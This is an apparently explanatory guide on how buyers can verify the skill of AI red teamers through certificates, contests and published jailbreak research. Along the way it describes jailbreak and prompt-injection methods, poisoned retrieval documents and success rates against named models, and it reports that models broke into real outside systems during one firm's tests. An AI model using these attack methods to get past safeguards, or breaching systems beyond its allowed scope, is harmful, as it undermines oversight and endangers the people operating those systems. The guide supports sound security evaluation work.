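# How buyers can check the expertise of commercial AI red teamers

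## What a buyer needs to know about a tester

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. The term comes from American war games, in which "red teams" played the enemy against "blue teams". Computer security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its summary of a December 2024 workshop on AI testing. Testers, the people who carry out the attacks, may be employees, contractors, competitors or volunteers. They typically get a description of what a model is not supposed to do, then try one approach after another until the model does it or time runs out.

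The best-known buyers of AI red teaming are the "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable models. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Ordinary businesses also buy red teaming, to test systems such as customer service chatbots and assistants that search personnel files. OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) for buyers who need to test either simple chatbots or more complex systems.

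Some sellers are specialist security firms. Scale AI, which is known for supplying labelled training data, also sells red teaming to labs, enterprises and public bodies. Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) describes Microsoft's alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts. OpenAI runs a bounty programme for outsiders who find safety flaws.

The buyer usually gets a set of findings that describe the inputs that caused the trouble, what the system did, and how serious it was. Scale rates each finding from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium), according to Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026). Many vendors add an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved their goal. A finding is of little use if nobody can repeat it, and OpenAI's bounty rules require an attack that hijacks a user's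 AI agent to work at least half the time.

A buyer should care who the tester is because red teaming, as CSET points out, can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A short list of findings may therefore come from a robust system or from a weak tester, and the two reports can look exactly alike.

### Three abilities

Expertise in AI red teaming covers at least three things. Attack skill is the ability to make an AI system do what its safeguards (its refusal training, filters and monitoring) are meant to prevent. Domain knowledge is an understanding of the field where the risk lies, such as virology, chemical synthesis or software exploitation. Grading is the ability to judge whether a system's answer is correct, complete and dangerous. Some engagements need only one. A test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen needs all three, and one tester may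 not have them all.

A tester can easily have attack skill without domain knowledge, or the reverse. Kahn reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original public contest was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. That record is evidence of attack skill, but not of the ability to spot a missing step in a chemical synthesis. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports in a footnote that domain experts struggled to use the base model, the raw version before any training to follow instructions, well enough to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. Strictly speaking, their difficulty was with handling an awkward model, since it had not yet had refusal training, but it still suggests that subject knowledge alone may not be enough to draw out what a model can do.

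Domain knowledge does not guarantee consistent grading either. AI developers now employ psychologists and psychiatrists as "safety experts" who score chatbot answers, according to Stanford University (2026). In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists the same 360 AI responses and the same scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a buyer would most want a firm answer. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was applying a coherent clinical philosophy, so carelessness probably does not explain the disagreement. The study had only three raters, and other clinicians have agreed well when scoring simulated chats with a different guide. Still, a buyer cannot assume that a licensed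 clinician's grades would match a colleague's.

That leaves attack skill and grading. A tester who talks a coding agent into building a network scanner has got past the safeguards, but may not know whether the scanner works or how much harm it could do. Oathout and colleagues have cyber experts judge what the agent built in a separate step after the attack. Their severity ratings also depend on context. The same working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. This is one vendor's account of its own practice, and it describes how the work is divided more than it measures what testers can't do, but the division is sensible.

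### Where "expert red teaming" came from

The history of the phrase "expert red teaming" explains some of the present confusion. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to probe GPT-4, which it released the following March. More than 50 people took part in what OpenAI called "expert red teaming". It chose them for prior research or experience in fields it listed as fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

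OpenAI defined "expert" broadly, as someone with "expertise informed by a range of domain knowledge and lived experiences". It acknowledged that its selection was biased towards people with advanced degrees or industry experience, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The broad definition suited OpenAI's purpose, because it did not yet know which risks the model posed and wanted many kinds of people looking for them.

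The recruitment became a standing arrangement in 2023, when OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network to paid domain experts. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field. Prior experience with AI systems was optional, and the criteria included "Technical ability (not required)". So from the start, "expert" in this trade has meant someone who knows a subject, whether or not they can break a model. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, legal, historical or ethical matters, so technical staff may have the opposite gap. A vendor who advertises "expert red teamers" may mean either group, and the buyer has to ask which.

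### What makes a signal informative

A signal of expertise is a fact about a tester that a buyer can observe and that is more common among capable testers than among others. If everyone who pays the fee gets a certificate, it carries no information about skill. A useful signal is hard to obtain without the ability in question. Practical exams, such as the one that the security training company OffSec sets for AI red teamers, are based on this idea.

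The buyer must also be able to check the signal with the body that issued the certificate, ran the contest or published the paper, because a line on a CV is only a claim. Checking is harder in this trade than in most because so much of the work is secret, and testers may be unable to show their strongest work. OpenAI warned members of its network that their projects might stay confidential indefinitely, and Gray Swan's private contests for frontier labs also run under non-disclosure agreements.

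Evidence of a tester's skill goes out of date quickly in AI. When Gray Swan opened its contest in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models (get them to answer requests their safeguards should block) within about a day. Many targets are now agents that browse the web and take actions, and the attacker may have to plant a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent will read. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that this takes significantly more technical expertise. A win from 2024 is therefore evidence of skill at an easier task. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience, so a recent record may be worth more than a long one.

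Finally, the signal of expertise has to be about the person who will do the work. A firm can win a contract on its founders' reputation and then staff it with new hires. Much published advice to buyers is about the firm. OWASP's guide, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, recommends vendors who produce novel findings and have humans verify the serious ones, and warns against those who pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work. This is good advice about methods, but it doesn't help a buyer establish who will do the verifying or whether they know the relevant subject, such as chemistry. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by listing qualifications for individual testers.

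### How much one signal is worth

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply for testing work and 200 of them are capable. If 60% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others hold a certain certificate, then 120 capable applicants and 160 incapable ones hold it. A buyer who picks a certificate holder at random has a 120 in 280 chance, or 43%, of getting someone capable.

| What the buyer knows | Capable | Not capable | Chance of capability |
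|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Holds the certificate, checked | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Claims the certificate, unchecked | 120 | 256 | 32% |
| Certificate and an independent second signal, both checked | 72 | 32 | 69% |
| Certificate and an overlapping second signal, both checked | 108 | 112 | 49% |

Capable applicants are three times as likely as incapable ones to hold the certificate, so holding it raises the odds that an applicant is capable from 1:4 to 3:4. That is a decent signal, but more than half the holders still cannot do the job, because incapable applicants far outnumber capable ones. Insisting on the certificate would also exclude 80 of the 200 capable applicants.

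Now suppose that nobody checks, and that 15% of the 640 incapable applicants without the certificate claim to have it, while capable applicants don't lie. That adds 96 false claims, and the chance that an applicant who claims the certificate is capable drops to 120 in 376, or 32%. The certificate loses half its value, which the buyer could have prevented by emailing the issuer.

A second signal of equal strength, also checked, triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, and raises the chance that the tester is capable to 69%. This holds only if the two signals are independent, meaning that having one doesn't make the other more likely, either among capable people or among incapable people. Real signals are seldom independent. The same course may prepare people for two exams, or a contest win may lead to an invitation and then a co-authored paper, so that three lines on the CV come from one good week.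 The table's last row supposes that 90% of capable certificate holders and 70% of incapable ones have the second signal, because the same studying earns both. In that case, paying for a second check raises the chance only from 43% to 49%.

A client list can make a tester look more thoroughly vetted than it is. Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests, worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Those four names count for much less than four separate endorsements if later clients hired the firm partly because earlier ones had. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that models from all four companies broke into real outside systems during Irregular's tests in 2026, and that the firm attributed the breaches to a single issue. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left test machines open to the internet, as Martin (2026)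 reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The breaches show that four famous clients are little evidence of how well a firm runs its tests, though they don't show that Irregular's testers lack attack skill.

### Why good results do not prove a good tester

A high attack success rate in a tester's last engagement doesn't prove that the tester is good, so it can't replace a check of credentials. The rate also depends on many other things, starting with the target. Oathout and colleagues report that when Scale ran the same 1,849 cyber misuse prompts against six models in September 2026, the weakest model produced a violation on 44% of them and the two best on under 1%.

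The instructions matter as well. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found very little uniformity. Some stated no expertise requirement, some asked for crowdworkers or lay people, and others asked for licensed professionals or security practitioners. In some exercises one person did everything, while others had separate people for prompting, judging and reporting. Two engagements sold under the same name may therefore have almost nothing in common.

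They then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For each version and each of five target models, one AI model wrote 100 attacks and revised them in response to the target's replies. This produced 22,500 attacks, and another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

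The same attacker's success rate varied with its instructions. It was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was also lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded target, the rate was 13.9% when the instructions named only "physical harm" and 5.3% when they named a specific harm, such as making the poison ricin. This last comparison matters to buyers of tests in high-severity domains, where misuse could cause mass harm, because a tester told to go straight for the worst case will tend to report a lower success rate.

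The evidence is uneven. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so some other feature of those texts may explain part of the difference. The attackers were also AI models. People might respond less to wording, because they can ask what a vague brief means or ignore a bad one, but they might also respond more. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies with human participants. Still, a buyer shown an impressive success rate has good reason, before crediting the tester, to ask which model was the target and what the testers' instructions were.

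## The OffSec AI Red Teamer exam and other security certificates

Exam results are easier to compare than success rates from client work, because all candidates attack the same kind of target under the same instructions. Security certificates for AI red teamers are very new. OffSec put its AI-300 course on sale on March 31, 2026, and opened the first exam slots for the OffSec AI Red Teamer certificate (OSAI) on July 15. The course starts at $1,749 and has 50 to 100 hours of material, according to OffSec's *AI-300*.

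OffSec recommends AI-300 to experienced security staff who already know a little about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but these are expectations more than entry requirements. OffSec says in *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) that candidates need neither machine-learning experience nor OSCP, its older certificate for penetration testers (people who break into computer systems with the owner's permission). Since almost anyone may enter, nearly all of OSAI's value as evidence of expertise has to come from the exam.

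### Twenty-four hours in a simulated company

Candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 to upload a report. OffSec's *January 2026 Content & Platform Update* (2026) announced a 48-hour exam, but by mid-March the company was describing a 24-hour one.

The network has ten machines, according to OffSec's exam guide. Six form two chains of three. Each chain starts from a machine that is open to the public and leads to the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. Another machine stands alone on the internal network. The last two have no flaws and are there for realism.

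A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, a conventional machine 10 and the domain controller 5. The total is 100, so five of the eight scoring machines must have AI weaknesses, and together those five are worth 75 points. The pass mark is also 75, so a candidate can miss one AI machine but not two, and nobody can pass on conventional hacking alone.

Candidates must also document each attack so that a competent reader could repeat it by copying and pasting. Poor documentation can reduce a machine's score to zero. This is a good skill to examine, because a finding that can't be repeated is of little use to a client. But an AI system may respond differently to the same input each time, which OffSec calls "the single biggest mental shift" for penetration testers. A client would therefore want to know how often an attack works, and the guide does not require candidates to report this.

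OffSec reversed its rule on AI help while it was preparing the exam. In March it said that candidates could use any reference material except AI chatbots. OffSec reasoned in its general policy at the time that using a chatbot was like getting help from another person, and that candidates would rely on it instead of applying their own methods. By July it allowed AI in the OSAI exam. The exam guide now "strongly" encourages candidates to use AI at every stage, and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam "extremely challenging".

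One argument for the new rule is that working testers use AI, so an exam without it would measure a way of working that is disappearing. But a pass now shows what a person and a model can do together. In OffSec's *Introducing OSAI* (2026), chief executive Ning Wang stresses the "Human Differential", the judgement calls that people still have to make. The exam may well test that judgement, since somebody has to direct the AI, but buyers can't tell from the certificate how much the candidate contributed. The models are also improving quickly, so unless OffSec keeps making the exam harder, a pass in 2028 will be weaker evidence of the candidate's skill than a pass in 2026.

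Other awarding bodies allow AI on certain conditions. TCM Security, for example, lets candidates use it if their report discloses where, why and how they did so. OffSec's guide requires OSAI candidates to document their commands and credit borrowed scripts, but not to disclose their use of AI. A buyer whose confidentiality terms bar outside AI models from the system being tested should ask an OSAI holder how they would work without them.

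### Checking a holder

OffSec is much stricter about checking who takes the exam. One of its employees supervises each exam remotely. Under OffSec's general proctoring rules, candidates must show government photo ID, scan the room with a webcam, share all their screens and leave the webcam on even during breaks. They may not have a phone or headphones at the desk. The supervisor can't hear the candidate, so the checks aren't complete, but it would be hard to send a stand-in.

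OffSec says the certificate carries the holder's legal name as it appears on their ID, so a buyer can compare it with the red teamer's ID. Certificates issued since April 5, 2022 also have a QR code that, according to OffSec, opens the holder's credential page. A forger can print a QR code too, so it is worth checking that the page belongs to Accredible, the service OffSec uses. If the holder has made the page private, the buyer can write to OffSec, whose *Academic Policy* reserves the right to disclose a certificate's status to anyone who asks. The buyer will learn only that the holder passed, because OffSec reports results as pass or fail.

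Everyone who passes the exam receives both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which expires after three years unless renewed, so a CV that lists both shows only one exam pass. OSCP has had a "plus" version on the same three-year terms since November 2024. Holders can keep a certificate current without another exam by earning 120 credits of continuing education and paying OffSec $145 a year. Conference talks and published research count towards the credits.

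Three years is a long time in AI red teaming, which has moved from chatbots to agents since 2024, so a buyer learns more from the exam date than from the plus sign in the certificate's name.

### The syllabus and the buyer's problem

OffSec (2026) divides AI-300 into eleven modules. The course starts with an introduction and a module on locating AI systems inside a network. It then covers agents, groups of agents that exchange messages, and retrieval systems, in which a model looks up documents before answering. An attacker who adds a false document to the collection can change the answers other users get. Other modules cover embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text, from which an attacker may be able to recover sensitive data), the links between models and outside tools, tampered models and datasets, and the servers these systems run on. The course ends with threat modelling and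 a practice engagement.

The OSAI certificate is a very close match for a company that wants to test an assistant that searches personnel files. The company's main worry is that an outsider will get at the files or take control of the assistant, and OSAI holders have carried out similar attacks under supervision.

The OffSec exam is a poor match for a lab that wants to know whether its model will help a poisoner. The syllabus has no module on getting past a model's refusals. OffSec teaches jailbreaking in a separate 30-hour course, which it recommends as preparation. Some skill presumably carries over, since hijacking an agent and jailbreaking a model both depend on finding words that override the model's instructions.

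The syllabus also doesn't cover judging biological or chemical content. The exam's design leaves little room for grading of any kind, because candidates prove they have broken into a machine by submitting the correct answer for it.

OffSec's academic policy forbids holders from implying that a certificate "covers areas outside its scope", and allows the company to suspend or withdraw the certificates of those who do. A tester who offered OSAI as proof of competence in chemical weapons would be breaking OffSec's rules.

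### Why an ordinary hacking certificate counts for cyber misuse

When the risk is cyber misuse, a general security certificate is direct evidence of domain knowledge, because penetration testers judge attack code as part of their job.

OSCP is a reasonable example of what such a certificate shows. According to OffSec, candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines and need 70 out of 100 points to pass. Three machines stand alone and three form a company network. On each standalone machine, candidates earn half the points for getting in and half for raising their access to full control. They must then document every step, as in the OSAI exam.

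The two exams allow very different tools. OSCP candidates may not use AI chatbots or programs that find and exploit flaws automatically, and they may use Metasploit, a popular library of ready-made attacks, on only one machine. OSCP is therefore better evidence than OSAI of what someone can do unaided.

Suppose a model under test writes a program for taking over a server, and the program crashes. Someone with no hacking experience might record this as a harmless failure. An OSCP holder is more likely to see that one wrong line caused the crash and that an attacker would fix it in minutes, which may change the severity rating.

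OSCP has limits even within cyber risk. OffSec has a separate qualification, OSED, for people who develop exploits, and a buyer who fears that a model could write attacks on previously unknown flaws should look for something at that level. OSCP also isn't evidence of skill at attacking AI. OffSec acknowledges that it doesn't cover everything an AI red teamer needs, such as how retrieval systems fail, though OffSec has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells a course to people who lack that knowledge.

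A buyer also should not count OSCP and OSAI as two independent signals, because OffSec markets OSAI to OSCP holders by telling them that their reconnaissance skills, exploitation methods and stamina in a 24-hour exam carry over.

### The rival certificates

EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* calls the certificate "hands-on", which overstates how practical the exam is. The six-hour exam has 65 multiple-choice questions and five practical ones, according to EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint*. If every question carried the same weight, a candidate could fail all five practical tasks and still score 93%, above EC-Council's pass marks, which range from 60% to 85% depending on the version of the exam. Jailbreaking is one topic in a block worth 8% of the exam, with no practical task. Governance and defence account for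 16%. To take the exam, candidates need either two years of work in information security or EC-Council's official training.

Verification of EC-Council's certificates is also weaker. EC-Council shows them on a public website called ASPEN, but holders can't use the site to prove that a listing is theirs. CertScore, a small site that ranks security professionals by their credentials, therefore treats the certificates as self-reported. A buyer can check more than CertScore can if they are able to compare the listing with the tester's ID, though a common name could still lead to a false match.

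Hack The Box, which runs an online hacking academy, designed the most realistic of these exams. Its *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced a seven-day practical exam for the COAE certificate, in which candidates assess the AI systems of a simulated company and submit a report of professional standard. Belt, who holds the certificate, describes the seven days as "unproctored" in *Retex*, an account of the course and the exam. A week-long assignment is more like real work than a 24-hour exam is, but it is much harder to supervise, so a buyer can't be sure that a certificate holder worked alone.

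The course content differs too, and Belt, a penetration tester by background, found the mathematics the hardest part. The course teaches evasion attacks, in which the attacker calculates small changes to an input, such as a few pixels in an image, that will push the model towards a wrong answer. This is valuable to a buyer who needs an image classifier tested, but less obviously useful for finding out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

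The AI Penetration Tester certificate (GAIPT) has the exam that comes closest to testing refusals. GIAC, the certification body linked to the training company SANS, sells it only together with a course until February 9, 2027, when it goes on general sale. GIAC describes a supervised, hands-on exam that covers prompt injection, retrieval systems, agents and "alignment issues", meaning ways a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. The associated course, SANS's *SEC536*, teaches how safety training works and why jailbreaks get past it, with laboratory exercises. Judging by these descriptions, GAIPT is closer than AI-300 to what a frontier lab needs, though the exam objectives require only that candidates "be familiar with" alignment issues. The exam doesn't cover biology or chemistry either.

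Buyers should not confuse GAIPT with GIAC's Offensive AI Analyst certificate (GOAA), which mostly covers using AI to attack other targets. GIAC lists phishing, deepfakes and AI-written malware among its topics. GOAA is the wrong certificate for an ordinary test of an AI product, but it may be quite a good one for grading cyber misuse, because its holders have studied what criminals would do with the model's help.

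| Certificate | Exam | Main content | Expiry | How a buyer checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI / OSAI+ | 24-hour practical and report, supervised, AI encouraged | Agents, retrieval systems, AI infrastructure | Never / 3 years | QR code or request to OffSec |
| OSCP / OSCP+ | Practical of just under 24 hours and report, supervised, AI chatbots banned | Breaking into conventional networks | Never / 3 years | QR code (since April 2022) or request to OffSec |
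| COASP | 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions, 6 hours | Broad AI security, including governance | Ask EC-Council | Public ASPEN page |
| COAE | 7-day practical and report, unsupervised | Adversarial machine learning, language models, AI applications | Ask Hack The Box | Ask Hack The Box |
| GAIPT | Hands-on, supervised | Prompt injection, retrieval systems, agents, alignment issues | 4 years | GIAC's holder directory or digital badge |
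| GOAA | 56 questions, 2 hours, some hands-on, supervised | Using AI to attack | 4 years | GIAC's holder directory or digital badge |

### Cheating

A certificate is worth less if people can cheat to get it or falsely claim to hold it, and OffSec has had trouble with both. In *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018), OffSec reported growing numbers of attempts to cheat in its practical exams, some by organised groups, and of people claiming certificates that they had never earned or that it had revoked. It gave no figures. It blamed the false claims partly on its own slow checks, because at the time it had to ask the holder's permission before confirming anything.

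OffSec responded with digital badges and remote supervision, which it had tested on hundreds of volunteers. It was already revoking cheaters' certificates and banning them for life, and its 2026 policy keeps both penalties. Supervision has since become stricter. In 2018, candidates could switch off the webcam during breaks and keep a phone in the room. Now the webcam must stay on during breaks, and phones are not allowed at the desk or on camera.

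Leaked exam material is harder to control. OffSec's *Certifications* help section includes advice for people who find exam reports, solutions or hints online, which suggests that the company expects some leaks. Hack The Box threatens legal action over published exam content, according to Belt. A leak could be especially damaging to OSAI, because candidates may search the web and consult AI during the exam. OffSec forbids them to use leaked material, but a supervisor would have to recognise it on the screen to enforce the ban.

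OffSec treats exam reports as strictly confidential, so even an honest certificate holder can't show a buyer the one piece of work that OffSec has graded.

### Whether a pass predicts good work

The awarding bodies offer little evidence that certified testers do better work than others. OffSec wrote in 2018 that employers actively recruit OSCP holders, but this is evidence of demand, and employers can be wrong about what a certificate is worth. The surveys OffSec quotes in support of OSAI have the same limitation. In one, by the professional body ISC2, 59% of cybersecurity professionals reported critical or significant skills gaps in their teams in 2025, up from 44% a year earlier. A skills shortage is a good reason to train people, but it doesn't show that those who pass an exam find more flaws.

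GIAC and EC-Council say they use statistical methods to set their pass marks. GIAC set the GOAA pass mark at 67% after what it calls a "psychometric standard-setting study", and EC-Council adjusts its pass mark for the difficulty of each set of questions. These methods make each exam equally hard for every candidate to pass, but they do not involve checking how candidates later perform at work.

To test whether an exam predicts the quality of later work, a study would need to record the results of a group of testers, including some who failed, and then have someone who didn't know the results judge their later work. The first OSAI exams took place in July 2026, so no study could yet have followed certificate holders through even six months of work.

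There is a common-sense argument for practical exams. Someone who has broken into five AI-connected machines has shown they can do it, while someone who passes a multiple-choice exam may only have recognised the right answers. The argument is weaker where the exam differs from the job. OSAI candidates know that OffSec has planted flaws for them to find, and they know when they have found one. A tester on a real engagement knows neither, and after a week of failure may have to decide whether the system is sound or they have missed something.

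OffSec itself advised in 2018 that employers and clients "should be able to test those skills" on their own. A buyer could give the tester half a day with two copies of a system, one with a planted flaw and one with that flaw repaired, and ask for a report on both, including how often each attack worked. The repaired copy would show whether the tester can report that an attack no longer works, something that earns no points in any of these exams.

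## The AI Security Leaderboard and what published attack research proves

Attack researchers test real systems, rather than the deliberately vulnerable ones used in exams, and publish what they find, so a buyer can judge part of their work directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an attacker could get four companies' flagship models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. They did the work for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. An experienced red teamer chose some of the attacks and a computer chose the rest at random, so the results also help to show how much difference a tester's experience makes.

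### One red teamer against chance

The researchers began with 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack combines several components, which allows more than 100 million valid combinations. The computer drew 1,000 of these, and the red teamer put together 500 based on experience of what tends to work. Both sets covered 23 basic approaches about evenly, so the red teamer could not rely on a single favourite.

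The targets were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others, each time dropping attacks that worked on fewer than half. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different harmful requests.

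| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the red teamer's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one domain. An attack by the red teamer was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The red teamer's attacks also worked in three or more domains more often.

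The red teamer's experience produced no universal jailbreaks on the two strongest models. Timm and colleagues write that expert guidance raised the average success rate on every model, although one of their captions limits this claim to the susceptible models. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, and the red teamer found none on Grok 4.5.

The researchers then checked whether the two methods had found the same weak points. They ranked the ten pairs of model and domain (Grok and Gemini, with five domains each) by how often the random attacks succeeded, and again by how often the red teamer's did. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red teamer attacked the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover different kinds of vulnerability.

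### How much the experience was worth

A sceptical buyer might conclude that expertise only saves time. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. A buyer who only wants to know whether a model is badly defended can therefore find out cheaply with an automated search. The five components that the red teamer favoured most, compared with random choice, also raised success in the random runs, while five that the red teamer left out had no effect or reduced it. A novice could probably have run the random attacks, noted which components helped and arrived at a similar shortlist.

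But the random attacks also relied on human expertise. Skilled people chose the 67 components that the computer combined, and rewrote them because they expected AI companies to have blocked exact copies of well-known jailbreaks.

The shared deck also makes the correlation less surprising, because someone who can only use existing components has little chance of discovering a new kind of weakness. Ten pairs also give only a coarse picture. The correlation shows that the same domains were easy for both methods on the same models, but the two attacks could still exploit quite different flaws within a domain.

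Much of a hired tester's work is reading the model's reply and trying something else. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target in this way because they cost far more to run. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the zeros for Claude and GPT do not show what the same red teamer could have done with a week and no limits on method.

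Finally, one person wrote all 500 expert attacks, so the result is good evidence about that person but much weaker evidence about experts in general. The study also compares an expert with chance, whereas a buyer usually has to choose between two people who both claim to be good. No ordinary security engineer did the same task, so readers can't tell from the study how much of the gap comes from rare skill rather than a few weeks' practice.

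### When attackers can adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did let attackers adapt. The team chose attacks to suit each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. It included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, several of whom had long records of breaking other people's defences. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, had co-written a 2017 paper on bypassing ten detection methods.

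All 12 defences failed, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of their inventors had reported rates near zero. One defence that had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks failed in 96% of cases. The most resistant filter failed in 71%. These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The same defence failed in 99% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 47% with GPT-5 Mini.

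The inventors of those defences were published researchers too. Many had tested their defences only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. So a paper showing that its author's own defence survived is weak evidence that the author can attack. Breaking someone else's defence is better evidence, because its inventor had a strong incentive to make it hold and can object if the break isn't real.

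Nasr and colleagues also compared human attackers with an automated search. They ran a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes, and they had also run the search on 29 of the contest's scenarios. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each.

The researchers point out that the comparison was uneven because it set a crowd of contestants against a single run of the search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. These individual results are the relevant ones for a buyer, who hires one person or a small team.

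The human attackers were contest entrants, so the results don't show how well Carlini or Nasr would do by hand. The comparison is also more than a year old. The automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and Google has since released Gemini 4. A buyer in late 2026 should not assume that a person working alone will beat an automated search, and could ask testers what they find that a search misses.

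### Reading a list of publications

A buyer should first find out whether the named tester did the attacking. Nasr and colleagues list who did what. Milad Nasr, Carlini and Chawin Sitawarin each ran a different kind of automated attack, while Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie organised the human attacks. Others advised, edited or helped the laboratories work together. All 14 can list the paper on their CVs, but a buyer who needs an automated attacker built should contact one of the first three.

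The FAR.AI report credits 11 people with technical work and four with communications, but it doesn't identify the red teamer who wrote the 500 expert attacks. If it's unclear who wrote a paper's attacks, the buyer can ask the tester which ones were theirs and then ask a co-author the same question.

The buyer also needs to know how strong the target was at the time. In July 2026, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 and required no particular skill, while a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would have been impressive. Like contest wins, papers go out of date quickly. The red teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. By mid-November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, had reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, newer models from two of the same companies.

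The hardest thing to assess is how the researchers judged success. In FAR.AI's test, an AI model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated scores matched their labels on 89% of these, but wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Agreement was initially 86%, and rose to 89% after the team rechecked the answers on which the labels and scores differed. The 89% slightly overstates agreement, because rechecking only those answers could only raise it.

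For a high-severity domain, the bigger gap is that nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The five labellers were not specialists in chemistry or biology, and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. Outside specialists had reviewed half of the requests, but not the models' answers. A universal jailbreak in the chemical domain therefore shows that a model gave detailed, relevant help with chemical weapons, but not that the help would work. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research suggesting that capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. They may well be right about the models, but a tester who lists the result on a CV has shown only that they can attack a model, not that they can judge whether its answers are correct.

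Nasr and colleagues warn that AI graders can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. A buyer should expect the same manual check from any paper that reports a very high success rate.

It also helps if somebody else has reproduced the result, but secrecy often makes this difficult. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report and offers the full version to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. A frontier lab could therefore repeat the attacks, but a bank that wants its chatbot tested probably could not. The bank would have to rely on another group having used the method successfully, ideally on a newer model.

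Confirmation by the affected company is stronger evidence still. FAR.AI sent its full report to frontier companies before publication so that they could correct errors. That is good practice, but notifying a company of a flaw doesn't show that the company agrees it exists. A public advisory, a fix that credits the tester or a bounty payment would be better evidence. A company's silence is weak evidence either way, since companies have reasons not to publicize their weaknesses.

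### Credits for reported flaws

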